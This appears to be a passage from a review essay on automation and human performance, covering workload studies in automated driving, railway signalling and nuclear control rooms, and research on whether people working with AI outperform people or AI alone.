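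High automation improved performance and lowered workload compared with both low automation and none. Low automation improved performance only moderately, and it worsened situation awareness and performance on the non-automated tasks. High automation also worsened performance on the non-automated tasks, but no more than low automation did. Students could return to manual control after either kind, as long as they knew the automation was off.

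These results support the first assumption better than the pooled data do, because workload was lower with the more automated system than with the less automated one, as well as lower with automation than with manual work. They don't fit the proposed boundary between analysing and choosing, since people did no worse when they had to take over from the system that recommended decisions. However, the students had used the automation only briefly, so they had little chance to lose the manual skills that Bainbridge worried about.

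## Workload in automated cars and control rooms

Most participants in the laboratory experiments were students who had only just learned the task, and nothing serious happened if their attention wandered. Drivers and control-room operators usually have years of practice, and their mistakes can kill people. They may therefore watch an automated system more closely than students do, or judge better when they don't need to.

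### Handing over the pedals, then the wheel

Drivers generally report less workload when the car does more of the driving. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (de Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) averaged drivers' ratings from 32 studies to compare manual driving with two kinds of automation. Adaptive cruise control keeps a distance from the car ahead while the driver steers. In highly automated driving, the car controls both speed and steering. Twelve studies also counted how many tasks drivers completed on an in-car display.

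| Average result | Manual | Adaptive cruise control | Highly automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated workload (0–100) | 43.5 | 38.6 | 22.7 |
| Display tasks completed (manual = 100%) | 100% | 112% | 261% |

Workload ratings were lower than in manual driving in 22 of 24 studies of cruise control and in all 15 studies of highly automated driving. The drop was larger with highly automated driving, but its size depends heavily on one series of experiments. Six of the 15 comparisons come from Young and Stanton's simulator, where the average rating fell from 61 to 15. In the other nine, it fell from 38 to 28. Designers can probably expect a drop closer to 10 points than to 46.

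A second task may explain the difference. Young and Stanton's drivers also compared figures on a display whenever they could, but de Winter and colleagues list no such task for the other nine comparisons. People who steer by hand must look at the road and correct the steering at least every three seconds, so a display task constantly competes with driving. Automated steering removes most of that conflict.

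Automation hardly helps drivers with secondary tasks that don't need the eyes. In one simulator study, drivers used a hands-free phone for a task in which they judged whether sentences made sense. They got an average of 67.0 right with cruise control and 67.3 without it. In another, 49 drivers played Twenty Questions, and their results did not differ significantly between manual and highly automated driving. There are few such studies, but they suggest that automation mainly frees the eyes and hands. Manual driving may already leave most people enough capacity to listen and talk.

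Heart rates also tended to fall, but this evidence is weak. In one experiment they averaged 82.3 beats a minute in manual driving, 78.0 with cruise control and 75.6 in highly automated driving. Every participant drove manually first and had the most automated session last, and heart rates drop anyway as people get used to an experiment.

Nearly all the studies used simulators, and the studies lasted an hour on average. Even in short sessions, drivers could become too relaxed. In one study, 25 people pressed a switch when a red lamp lit up. They took 1.73 seconds to respond in highly automated driving, compared with 1.06 seconds in manual driving. Many of them complained of feeling drowsy during the automated sessions, which lasted about ten minutes each.

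### Cars that the driver must keep watching

Vasta and Biondi combined 41 articles (1,482 participants in total) that compared manual driving with driving a level 2 car, which the driver must supervise throughout. For workload, they had 47 results from 26 groups of drivers, half of them on real roads and half in simulators.

They expressed each result as a standardised difference, which is the change divided by a standard deviation, so that different measures could be compared. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If ratings on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 20, a difference of 0.5 corresponds to 10 points. In the table, positive numbers mean that workload was higher in manual driving than with automation.

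| Workload measure | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All measures together | 0.039 | −0.076 to 0.154 |
| Behavioural, mostly response times | −0.132 | −0.242 to −0.022 |
| Physiological | −0.028 | −0.171 to 0.115 |
| Self-ratings | 0.226 | −0.038 to 0.489 |
| Self-ratings, second task in both kinds of driving | 0.578 | 0.308 to 0.847 |
| Self-ratings, no second task | 0.059 | −0.262 to 0.381 |

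The overall interval is narrow, so the average difference is probably small. But the overall figure of 0.039 averages measures that point in different directions, so it doesn't describe any of them well. Drivers tended to feel less loaded but responded slightly more slowly.

The behavioural result is weak evidence that supervising a car is harder than driving it. Nine of the ten behavioural measures were response times on the detection response task, and people can respond slowly when their workload is too low as well as when it is too high. Only two of the eight studies individually found a significant effect.

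In two experiments, drivers' ratings of their workload conflicted with another measure of it. Stapel and colleagues tested 16 people on real roads, who rated their workload higher when driving by hand but responded more slowly with the automation on. Solís-Marcos and colleagues found that 20 drivers in a simulator also rated manual driving as more mentally demanding, but their brains responded less strongly to occasional odd sounds during automated driving, which is usually a sign of higher workload. Disengagement could also explain both the slower responses and the weaker brain responses, in which case the ratings would be the better guide to how hard the drivers were working.

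The clear drop in ratings when drivers had a second task fits the pattern in Young and Stanton's experiments. Automation seems to relieve drivers noticeably when something else competes for their attention, but only a little when they just have to supervise. However, only five studies gave drivers a second task in both kinds of driving, while 12 gave them none, and those five may have differed from the rest in other ways. Self-ratings were also the only type of measure whose results varied between studies by more than chance would explain.

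The two reviews can't establish that level 2 automation leaves workload unchanged while more advanced automation reduces it, because they classify some of the same experiments differently. Both include studies by Damböck and colleagues and by Saxby and colleagues, which de Winter and colleagues counted as highly automated driving and Vasta and Biondi as partial automation. De Winter and colleagues counted as highly automated any system that controlled speed and steering together, whether or not drivers had to watch the road. Vasta and Biondi also included many more on-road studies and used measures other than ratings.

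### Where drivers look

Drivers looked away from the road more when the car was steering. The pooled difference was −0.513, with an interval from −0.733 to −0.294. The increase was larger for glances at the instrument panel (−0.655) than for glances at other places off the road (−0.395).

Level 2 automation requires continuous supervision, but these drivers apparently supervised less than they were supposed to, which complicates the workload result. Their workload may have stayed about the same because they replaced some of the driving with other activities, or because supervising took up the capacity that the automation freed. Vasta and Biondi favour the explanation that drivers look for something to do when the demands of driving fall below a comfortable level. In either case, the figures reflect how drivers actually supervise, and a driver who never looked away might find the job harder.

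Drivers also did slightly more non-driving tasks, such as texting or using the radio, with a difference of −0.281. The increase came mainly from three simulator groups (−0.756), and there was no significant change in the on-road studies (−0.109). Drivers may be more careful in real traffic. In most of the on-road studies, researchers also rode along or restricted phone use, so ordinary drivers may do more of these tasks than the studies suggest.

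Unpublished studies could have distorted some of these figures. If researchers publish striking results more readily, the small studies in print will mostly be those that happened to find a large effect. Vasta and Biondi checked for this by testing whether less precise studies reported larger effects. This was true for workload (a rank correlation of 0.341) and non-driving tasks (0.564), but not for where drivers looked (0.099). Three studies with non-significant workload results also gave too little information for the analysis.

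Vasta and Biondi take the apparent bias as further support for their conclusion that workload doesn't differ, since the missing results are probably null. That is reasonable for the overall average, which was already close to zero. But the same bias could have exaggerated the drop in ratings with a second task and the small rise in response times, so both should carry less weight than the finding on where drivers look.

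### Experience and time at the wheel

New users may find automation more tiring than experienced users do because they don't yet know what it can do. In Stapel's experiment, only drivers who had experience with automated cars rated their workload lower when using the automation. Inexperienced drivers reported no difference, and other studies that tested only inexperienced drivers have generally found the same. Many studies put people in an unfamiliar car for an hour or two, so they may underestimate how much automation reduces the workload of regular users.

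But experienced users may get some of that relief by supervising less. Two studies, one by Naujoks and colleagues and one by Solís-Marcos and colleagues, found that only experienced drivers turned to other tasks more when the automation was on. Vasta and Biondi suggest that these drivers trust the system too much. Alternatively, the drivers might have learned correctly which stretches of road it handles well. Distinguishing the two explanations would require knowing how often the drivers actually had to step in.

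Being able to choose when to use automation might also affect workload. In a study by Cooper and colleagues, 30 people drove partly automated cars for six to eight weeks, sometimes under instructions to use or avoid the automation and sometimes as they liked. The researchers judged workload from signs of fatigue on video. Vasta and Biondi suggest that some of the workload of partial automation comes from being made to use it, but their text and table give different results for the study. According to the text, drivers following instructions had lower workload with automation than without it, but according to the table, their workload with automation was no different from manual driving and higher than when they could choose. The idea is plausible, since people with a choice can switch automation on where it helps them, but it needs better evidence.

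The length of the drive has no consistent effect. Saxby and colleagues found similar workload ratings for manual and automated driving after 10 and 30 minutes, but lower ratings for automated driving after 50. According to de Winter and colleagues, this was because the workload of manual driving rose. In three other studies, response times increased faster over the drive when the car was steering. Together, these results might mean that long automated drives leave people comfortable but slow to react. But McDonnell and colleagues found that response times shortened during automated drives, perhaps because the drivers were getting used to the car.

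### Expert signallers and three levels of automation

Automation reduced workload much more clearly in a railway control room. British signallers choose each train's route through their area, while a separate safety system, the interlocking, prevents them from setting conflicting routes. In *Impact of automation*, Balfe, Sharples and Wilson tested six signallers from a large London signal box, all with at least five years' experience there. The signallers used a training simulator that works like their real workstation and covered their usual area and timetable.

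At the lowest level of automation, signallers set every route by hand. At the middle level, they could set up automatic routes that every arriving train would follow, but had to cancel a route and set another for any train going elsewhere. At the highest level, software used the timetable to set routes and decide which train should go first.

Each signaller worked for 30 minutes at each level, in varying order. Halfway through, the researchers closed a platform at a busy station, so that trains had to go round it. Every two minutes, the signallers rated their workload from 1 to 9 on a scale designed for their job.

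| Average result | By hand | Automatic routes | Route-setting software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload before the closure | 4.40 | 3.31 | 1.77 |
| Workload after the closure | 5.52 | 4.37 | 3.69 |
| Performance against the timetable | 75% | 82% | 85% |
| Seconds using the trackerball, per 15 minutes | 389 | 185 | 108 |
| Seconds sitting back and watching, per 15 minutes | 22 | 236 | 365 |

Rated workload fell significantly with each increase in automation. Performance was significantly better at the two higher levels than by hand, but it did not differ significantly between those two levels, and two of the six signallers did best at the middle level.

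The ratings reflect more than how much the signallers used their hands. When they set all the routes manually, the closure raised their ratings without increasing their use of the trackerball. They presumably had more to think about, since they had to work out new routes and deal with delays.

The closure raised workload most with the route-setting software, by 1.92 points, compared with 1.06 at the middle level and 1.12 by hand. Balfe, Sharples and Wilson see signs of clumsy automation in this jump. The software's advantage shrank, but signallers using it during the closure still reported less workload than when they set routes by hand in normal conditions.

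Some of the remaining work came from controlling the software. Signallers can place a "reminder" on a signal or piece of track to block its use, which is mainly a safety measure. With the software, they spent about 14 seconds in each 15-minute period placing reminders, compared with 2 or 3 seconds at the lower levels. They evidently used the reminders to stop the software from sending trains where signallers didn't want them. At the middle level, signallers had to set up the automatic routes at the start of each session, and their ratings briefly rose.

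These results are more favourable to automation than Balfe's earlier interviews, which suggested that it did not reduce workload during disruption and might have increased mental work. The type of disruption may explain the difference. The researchers chose a platform closure because it needed little communication and little use of the rule book. Real disruption often requires a lot of both, including phone calls that route-setting software can't make. The experiment also had only six participants, lasted half an hour at each level and relied on self-ratings of workload, without a secondary task or a physiological measure.

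### Nuclear crews and the lumberjack effect

Nuclear operators reported no such reduction in workload. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) analyses an experiment in which licensed crews followed realistic procedures to test the pressure relief system in a full-scale power plant simulator. The experiment compared manual work with three degrees of support from a computerised procedure system.

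The results did not fit the lumberjack model. More automation had no detectable effect on workload or on handling a failure, and situation awareness rose instead of falling. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model was of little use to designers of complex systems.

Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts began with the evidence behind the model, most of which came from students. Their paper, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, lists four experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis that tested other people, only one of them with a workload result. That experiment studied air traffic controllers and found no relation between workload and the degree of automation. The general claim that automation lowers workload therefore had almost no support from studies of professionals at work.

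Slides from Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 talk, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe other control-room experiments with similarly unexpected results. In one, automated procedures made routine work more efficient but had no effect on workload, situation awareness or the handling of failures. However, the participants were mostly engineers and worked alone instead of in crews. In another, automation brought a simulated plant from a cold start to half power. The researchers found 17 moments when operators had probably lost track of events, but closer analysis did not reveal the expected harm to performance.

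They also tried to calculate how automated each of six realistic scenarios was. They counted the actions of automatic devices, added up how long the devices had been active, and in some versions subtracted the operators' manual interventions. Different formulas could produce almost any ranking of the scenarios. If researchers can't tell which of two situations in a plant is more automated, they can't test whether more automation lowers workload there. This is a more serious problem for the first assumption than one negative experiment, although it applies less to a procedure system whose designers can switch particular functions on and off.

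### Five objections

In 2020, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the nuclear experiment had not tested the model properly. They raised five objections:

- *The plant failed, not the automation.* A valve failed to close while the procedure system went on working. Software that helps crews deal with faults could well improve their handling of such a fault.
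- *The situation awareness measure was unsuitable.* Operators rated how important different readings were. Knowing that a valve matters is different from knowing whether it is open.
- *The operators' own opinions got too little weight.* Their ratings of problems with being "out of the loop" followed the trend that the model predicts.
- *There were few crews.* With eight crews in each condition, the experiment may have missed real differences, and its report did not state how likely it was to detect them.
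- *There was no measure of routine performance.* Without one, nobody can compare the benefits when automation works with the harm when it fails.

The objection about the valve is the strongest one against the findings on failure, because a crew that loses its procedure software has to carry on without help, and this experiment never put crews in that position. The objection has little bearing on the workload result, since the lumberjack model predicts lower workload while the automation works, and the automation worked here. The small number of crews is a better reason for caution about that result, because the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction in workload.

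The statistics in the 2018 slides, which appear to come from the same experiment, also support the complaint about the operators' opinions. The rise in situation awareness was only borderline significant (p = 0.05), while the trend in the out-of-the-loop ratings was clearly significant. Giving the first result more weight than the second is hard to justify without a strong general distrust of ratings.

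It is also unclear whether the study measured routine performance. Jamieson and Skraaning's 2018 article lists the relation between automation and routine performance as zero, again for what appears to be the same experiment. But Wickens and colleagues quote the 2019 paper as saying that the study had no such measure. The researchers may have changed their minds about whether a task that includes a stuck valve counts as routine.

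In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each of the objections and kept their sceptical conclusion. They had already addressed some likely criticisms in the 2018 talk, arguing that experiments with very similar methods at the same laboratory had found the effects researchers expected, and that the awareness measure had responded to changes of scenario in another study. This makes it less likely that their methods were too crude to find anything, but it doesn't show that this experiment could have detected a change in workload.

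Both sides made weaker claims than their papers' titles suggest. Wickens and colleagues accepted that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators and left open whether the model applies to them. The nuclear experiment is a good reason for designers not to assume that procedure software will lower a crew's workload, but it is too small to show that the software won't.

### What counts as an automation failure

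The stuck valve led to a wider argument about what counts as an automation failure. If a faulty sensor reports the valve as closed, the procedure software tells the crew to go on to the next step. The software has worked as its programmers intended, but its advice is wrong. Under a narrow definition, only the sensor has failed, while a broad one counts any unexpected behaviour by the automation as a failure, even if every component works.

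In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that very narrow or very broad definitions of automation failure make it harder to explain how people respond. They use three aviation incidents to show what the narrow definition leaves out, and propose a classification of failures for researchers to use in experiments. In *Framing Automation and Human Error* (2024), van Paassen, Landman and colleagues offer a complementary classification that divides up the problem differently. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) emphasises the information displayed to the crew, because automation can contribute to an accident while performing as designed. In *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Chiou discusses the difficulties that arise with the concept as researchers include more of the surrounding organisation,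 and sees benefits in having several definitions.

The definition chosen affects what a workload experiment measures. If the software stops, the crew knows at once that it has more to do. If the software gives wrong advice, workload may stay low until somebody notices, then rise sharply as the crew works out which earlier steps it can still trust. An experiment that only switches the automation off will not measure this delayed rise.

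In a more recent nuclear study, *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared several degrees of automation in a simulated steam-generator task. Two schemes gave the best combined results, one highly automated and one in which the operator and the computer act by agreement. This is encouraging for fairly high automation, but it doesn't settle the workload question, because a good combined result doesn't show that operators had less work.

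### What the person can stop watching

The amount of work the machine does doesn't fully explain these results. Drivers with no second task report about the same workload in a level 2 car as when they drive by hand, even though the car does nearly all the physical work. When route-setting software takes over most of a signaller's routine work, the signaller's workload falls by more than half.

A more likely explanation is that signallers can safely stop watching for a while. The interlocking still prevents conflicting routes, so a poor decision by the software will usually delay a train rather than cause a crash. Signallers using the software spent about 40% of their time sitting back. A driver who sits back may have only a second or two to react when the car makes a mistake. The nuclear crews probably couldn't safely ignore much either, because they had a fault to deal with and remained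 responsible for the plant, however many steps the software handled.

Experience and the demands of other tasks fit this explanation. The signallers had worked with their software for years and knew how to limit what it did, while many of the drivers were using theirs for the first time. Drivers' ratings fell clearly only when they had a second task, perhaps because it gave them something to do when they weren't steering. But that relief may depend on drivers looking away from the road when they should be watching it.

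The settings differ in many other ways, and the large fall in workload among signallers is based on six people's self-ratings. A better test would keep the car and the road the same and change only what the driver has to watch. On a closed track, some drivers could supervise continuously while others read until alerted by a reliable warning. If the explanation is right, workload should fall much further for the readers than for the supervisors, as measured by both a listening task and their own ratings.

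## Whether people and machines perform better together as automation rises

The railway signallers kept trains closer to the timetable with automatic routes than by hand, but the more automated route-setting software brought no clear further improvement. Whether automation improved performance in that experiment therefore depends on the conditions being compared.

Researchers make three different comparisons, and it is easy to mistake the result of one for another:

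- *The pair against the person alone.* Does the person do better with the machine's help?
- *The pair against the machine alone.* Does the machine's work get better when a person is involved?
- *The pair at one degree of automation against the pair at another.* Should the machine do more of the task?

Suppose a radiologist finds 80% of tumours, a program finds 90%, and the two together find 87%. The hospital could advertise that the program raises the radiologist's detection rate by seven points, although adding the radiologist lowers the program's rate by three. The hospital can't tell from either figure whether the program should highlight suspicious areas or write the diagnosis itself. It would have to test those two versions against each other, and the second assumption is about this kind of comparison.

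### Programmers with and without AI

In the best-known recent test comparing people working with AI to people working alone, people did worse with AI. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which 16 developers completed 246 tasks in mature software projects, on which they had an average of five years' experience. The researchers randomly decided whether a developer could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, developers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

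Tasks took the developers 19% longer with AI, although they had forecast that it would cut their time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%. A developer would have needed about 71 minutes with AI for a job that takes an hour by hand, and would have thought it took 48. They may have judged the time by how hard they had worked, although the trial can't show this.

The result describes the tools of early 2025 and is now mainly of historical interest. METR, which ran the trial, started a second one in August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new recruits 4% less (interval from 15% less to 9% more) (METR, 2026). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group.

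METR calls these data very weak evidence and thinks they probably understate the benefit. A trial of this kind needs developers willing to do any given task without AI, and they were becoming hard to find. Some declined to take part, perhaps partly because the pay had dropped from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 without it.

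Withholding tasks from a trial can distort the result a lot. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take equally long by hand, and AI cuts the time by 10% on seven of them and by 90% on the other three. If the developer withholds those three, the measured saving is 10%, while the true average is 34%. Some developers also couldn't say how long a task had taken, because they had worked on something else while the agent was running.

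Surveys avoid this problem but depend on people's own estimates, which were off by about 40 percentage points in the first trial. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much more value they created with AI, as well as how much faster they worked. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* reports that they estimated 1.4 to 2 times as much value. Gains in value and speed can differ because people take on different tasks when they have AI. If AI cuts the time needed to build a dashboard from ten hours to one, the work is ten times faster, but its maker might not have thought the dashboard worth more than an hour's work.

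Faster individuals don't necessarily make a faster team, either. O'Reilly also cites an analysis by CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests of software. The number of these runs rose by 59%, but the median team completed 7% less work on its main branch, the version of the code it releases from. The figures fit the idea that testing and review become the bottleneck when code gets easier to write, but they don't isolate the effect of AI, and the rise may come from a minority of very active teams.

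### People with AI against the better of the two

None of the programming studies measured what the AI would have achieved alone, which in early 2025 was probably not much on tasks of this kind. When a machine can do the whole task, it can replace the person as well as assist them. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The table gives standardised differences, and positive numbers mean the pair did better.

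| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Same, where the person was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| Same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Same, tasks of choosing between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Same, tasks of creating something | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |

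The +0.64 in the first row is weak evidence of successful collaboration when the AI is more accurate than the person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that people could then improve by following the AI every time, which raises the question of why they are involved at all. There may be legal or ethical reasons to involve them, but accuracy is a reason only if the pair also beats the machine.

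The −0.23 also needs some care, because results varied enormously between experiments. The baseline was whichever of the person or the AI scored higher, and where their scores were close, this was partly luck, which makes the baseline slightly too hard to beat. More importantly, in over 95% of the systems a person saw the AI's answer and then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the job, and their average effect was positive but far too uncertain to mean much (+0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87). The meta-analysis is therefore mostly about people taking advice from AI, which is one of many ways to combine people with machines.

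The experiments date from January 2020 to June 2023, so they tested much weaker AI than people use now. As models improve, more tasks should fall into the fourth row of the table, where the person's involvement did the most harm. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a recent paper on matching photographs of faces, reports that people with AI advice were no more accurate than the AI alone in any of the earlier studies it discusses.

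A more hopeful reading is that most experiments gave people no chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalyses the 74 papers that Vaccaro and colleagues used. Human–AI pairs did somewhat better, relative to the better partner working alone, in studies where participants were told whether their answers were right. AI explanations were associated with a gain when people also got this feedback and with a loss when they didn't. This makes sense, since people who never learn the right answer can't find out which explanations to believe. But the studies differed in many other respects, and the paper calls for experiments that vary the feedback directly.

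*AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) uses a trivia tournament to show how well people and AI can do together under favourable conditions. Twenty-three experienced quiz players formed teams, and each team picked two AI agents from a pool of 16. On some questions, the players agreed on an answer by themselves, saw the agents' answers and explanations, and then gave a final answer.

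| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Players before seeing the AI answers | 42.8% |
| One of the team's agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| The better agent for each question, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Players after seeing the AI answers | 81.7% |

The players were much less accurate than the average agent but still improved on it by 22 points, which is the opposite of the usual result. When the agents disagreed and one was right, teams chose the right one 27% of the time at first and 75% later.

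However, the writers had designed the questions so that the strengths of people and AI would complement each other. The players' first answers didn't count towards the score, so the 42.8% may understate what they could do. The strongest of the 16 agents got about 80% right across the question set, hardly less than the teams, so an organiser who only wanted correct answers might have done as well with that agent and no players. The agents also ran on older models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

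### When a human check adds value

Whether a check helps depends on two things the person does, namely correcting the machine's errors and spoiling its correct answers. If the machine is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person corrects a share *c* of its errors and spoils a share *s* of its correct answers, then:

accuracy after checking = a × (1 − s) + (1 − a) × c

Take a careful checker who corrects half of the errors and spoils only 2% of the correct answers.

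| Machine alone | After checking | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 85.0% | +12.0 |
| 90% | 93.2% | +3.2 |
| 99% | 97.5% | −1.5 |

The checker is equally good in every row. But as the machine improves, the checker has fewer errors to correct and more correct answers to spoil, and above an accuracy of about 96% checking does more harm than good. In general, checking improves accuracy only if *c* is more than *a* ÷ (1 − *a*) times *s*. If the machine is right 90% of the time, the person has to correct errors at more than 9 times the rate at which they spoil correct answers. If it is right 99% of the time, they have to do so at more than 99 times that rate.

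Vaccaro and colleagues describe two experiments with the same design and equally accurate AIs, in which people and AI together did worse than the AI alone in one and better in the other. In the first, people sorted fake hotel reviews from real ones. People alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 69%. By the formula, people must have replaced at least 5% of the AI's correct answers with wrong ones, and more if they corrected any of its errors. In the second, people identified birds in photographs. People alone scored 81%, the AI alone 73%, and the two together 90%, so people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors.

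Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. That is probably true on average, but the trivia players were worse than their agents and could still tell when to trust them. A person doesn't have to be better overall, but does need to have knowledge the machine lacks or be able to test an answer without having to produce it.

The formula counts every mistake equally, but in many jobs some mistakes do more harm than others. Suppose letting an error through does ten times as much harm as spoiling a correct answer, perhaps because spoiling one only causes a delay. For the machine that is right 99% of the time, the check then prevents 0.01 × 0.5 × 10 = 0.05 units of harm per case and causes 0.99 × 0.02, or about 0.02. The check is worth having even though it lowers accuracy, provided the person's time costs less than the net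 harm it prevents.

The best setting for an automatic alarm also changes when a person checks its alerts. Designers usually tune the alarm for the best balance of detections and false alarms. *Systems with Human Monitors* treats the alarm and its operator as one system and finds that this setting doesn't give the best result for the two together. For example, a more sensitive setting may work better if the operator checks every alert and weeds out the false ones, but worse if frequent alerts make the operator stop checking.

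People may also want to keep a say for reasons largely unrelated to accuracy. In a survey of 289 US adults by Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, respondents often wanted AI agents to do much of a task while a person kept oversight or the final decision. Following this preference does not necessarily improve the results.

### How often the automation fails

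The lumberjack effect, for which the 18 pooled laboratory experiments gave some evidence, complicates the comparison of more automation with less. If the more automated system does better while it works and worse when it fails, the better choice overall depends on how often it fails:

average score = (1 − failure rate) × routine score + failure rate × score in a failure

Suppose a team with low automation scores 90 when the automation works and 70 when it fails. With high automation, the scores are 97 and 20. The last column of the table shows the same high automation in a job where failure is disastrous and scores −1,000.

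| Failure rate | Low automation | High automation | High automation, disastrous failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 89.9 | 96.6 | 91.5 |
| 1% | 89.8 | 96.2 | 86.0 |
| 5% | 89.0 | 93.2 | 42.2 |
| 20% | 86.0 | 81.6 | −122.4 |

Compared with low automation, high automation scores 7 points more in routine work and 50 fewer in a failure, so it scores higher on average as long as the failure rate stays below 7 ÷ (7 + 50), or about 12%. If high automation scores −1,000 in a failure, the deficit grows to 1,070 points and the limit drops to 7 ÷ (7 + 1,070), or about 0.65%.

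Such a low limit is also hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is under 12%, a tester needs about 23 cases in a row without a failure. For 0.65%, the tester needs about 460. A team that tries out a new agent for a week may see no failures and still not know whether the agent's failure rate is below the limit.

The calculation assumes that both systems fail equally often, which may not be true. It also treats the score during a failure as fixed. If people lose practice as failures become rarer, as Bainbridge expected, a more reliable system could have a worse score when it does fail. Laboratory experiments can measure both scores, but they can't determine which system would perform better in practice, because that depends on the failure rate, and researchers schedule the failures themselves.

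Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, applied the same kind of reasoning to the choice between a person and a machine for detecting faults. Their method needs the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and the probability of a fault. Leaving out the benefits, the expected cost per case is:

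fault rate × miss rate × cost of a miss + (1 − fault rate) × false-alarm rate × cost of a false alarm

Suppose an operator misses 20% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal cases, while a detector misses 5% and raises a false alarm in 5%. A miss counts as a loss of 1,000 and a false alarm as a loss of 10. If 1% of cases contain a fault, the average loss per case is about 2.1 for the operator and 1.0 for the detector. If only 0.1% do, it is 0.30 for the operator and 0.55 for the detector, because most of the detector's loss now comes from false alarms. The detector is the better choice only when the fault rate is above about 0.27%. Sheridan and Parasuraman note that this method can also compare modes of automation, so a designer could use it to choose between a system that recommends an action and one that takes it.

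### Pilots who kept the final step

Even when the automation doesn't fail, more of it can improve one part of a job and worsen another. In Hancock's flight simulation, pilots under partial automation let the computer find and identify targets but released the weapon themselves. Pilots responded to the monitoring task faster under partial automation (3.28 seconds on average) than under full automation (3.81 seconds), but they stayed closer to the flight path under full automation. Their workload ratings did not differ between the conditions.

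Hancock takes the faster responses as support for leaving weapon release to the pilot. There may be good moral reasons for that, but the performance data are mixed. Both differences only just reached statistical significance with 12 pilots, and nobody has established how much steering accuracy a tenth of a second is worth. The attacks themselves can't be compared, because the pilots had no part in them under full automation.

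The design may also have slowed the pilots down under full automation. To make sure they kept watching, the researchers told them they would have to report afterwards how many targets the computer had correctly destroyed. Keeping that count was an extra task that could account for half a second.

### More or less involvement with an AI agent

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, ran a larger experiment of the same kind with an AI agent. They gave 248 people six everyday tasks in a simulated environment, such as booking a flight or paying a credit card bill. The agent first wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step. Depending on the group, participants could edit the plan, approve or correct each step, do both, or do neither. The table shows how often the tasks were completed correctly.

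| Task | Fully automatic | User checks the steps | User edits the plan | User does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |
| Currency exchange (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Setting an alarm (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

Involving people brought no statistically significant gain overall, even though the agent failed nearly half the time. The reasons varied by task. The currency exchange plan combined two transactions in one step, and the agent always missed one unless someone split the step. The alarm plan was already correct, so editing it couldn't help and often made it worse. On the trip task, the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who checked the steps could catch this, but those who could only edit the plan couldn't.

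Involving people helped where it gave them access to the step that was going wrong. But editing plans raised mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and taking part in the execution affected people's effort and their sense of how well they had done. On these tasks, full automation gave people less work and produced about the same result.

The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old and weak model, so the percentages are weak evidence about today's agents. A better agent would write fewer flawed plans, so editing them would help even less on tasks this simple. On harder tasks, the plans might still contain many errors, but people would need more skill to find them.

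*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) used a harder task and a much newer AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Twenty professionals had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The data did not record who had left, so the participants had to find a reasonable substitute for that information. The more involved people stayed, the less complete their work was (rank correlation −0.59), but the better they understood it (+0.73). Those who understood their work well had finished 30% of the task on average, while the others had finished 76%.

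The study is small, and people chose how much to delegate, so the correlations don't prove that involvement caused either result. The time limit also favoured people who let the agent work without interruption. The careful workers might have finished too if they'd had a few days, as job applicants did when the company used the task for hiring.

More complete work was not more valid. Validity averaged 62% among participants who understood their work well and 51% among the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the 15 models that participants managed to build, 11 had a serious flaw that none of their makers noticed. The participants who finished the most work often could not explain how their own model worked, which they would need to know to repair it. Counting finished work therefore measures only routine performance, which more automation appeared to improve.

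## How trust and automation bias change with experience, reliability and load

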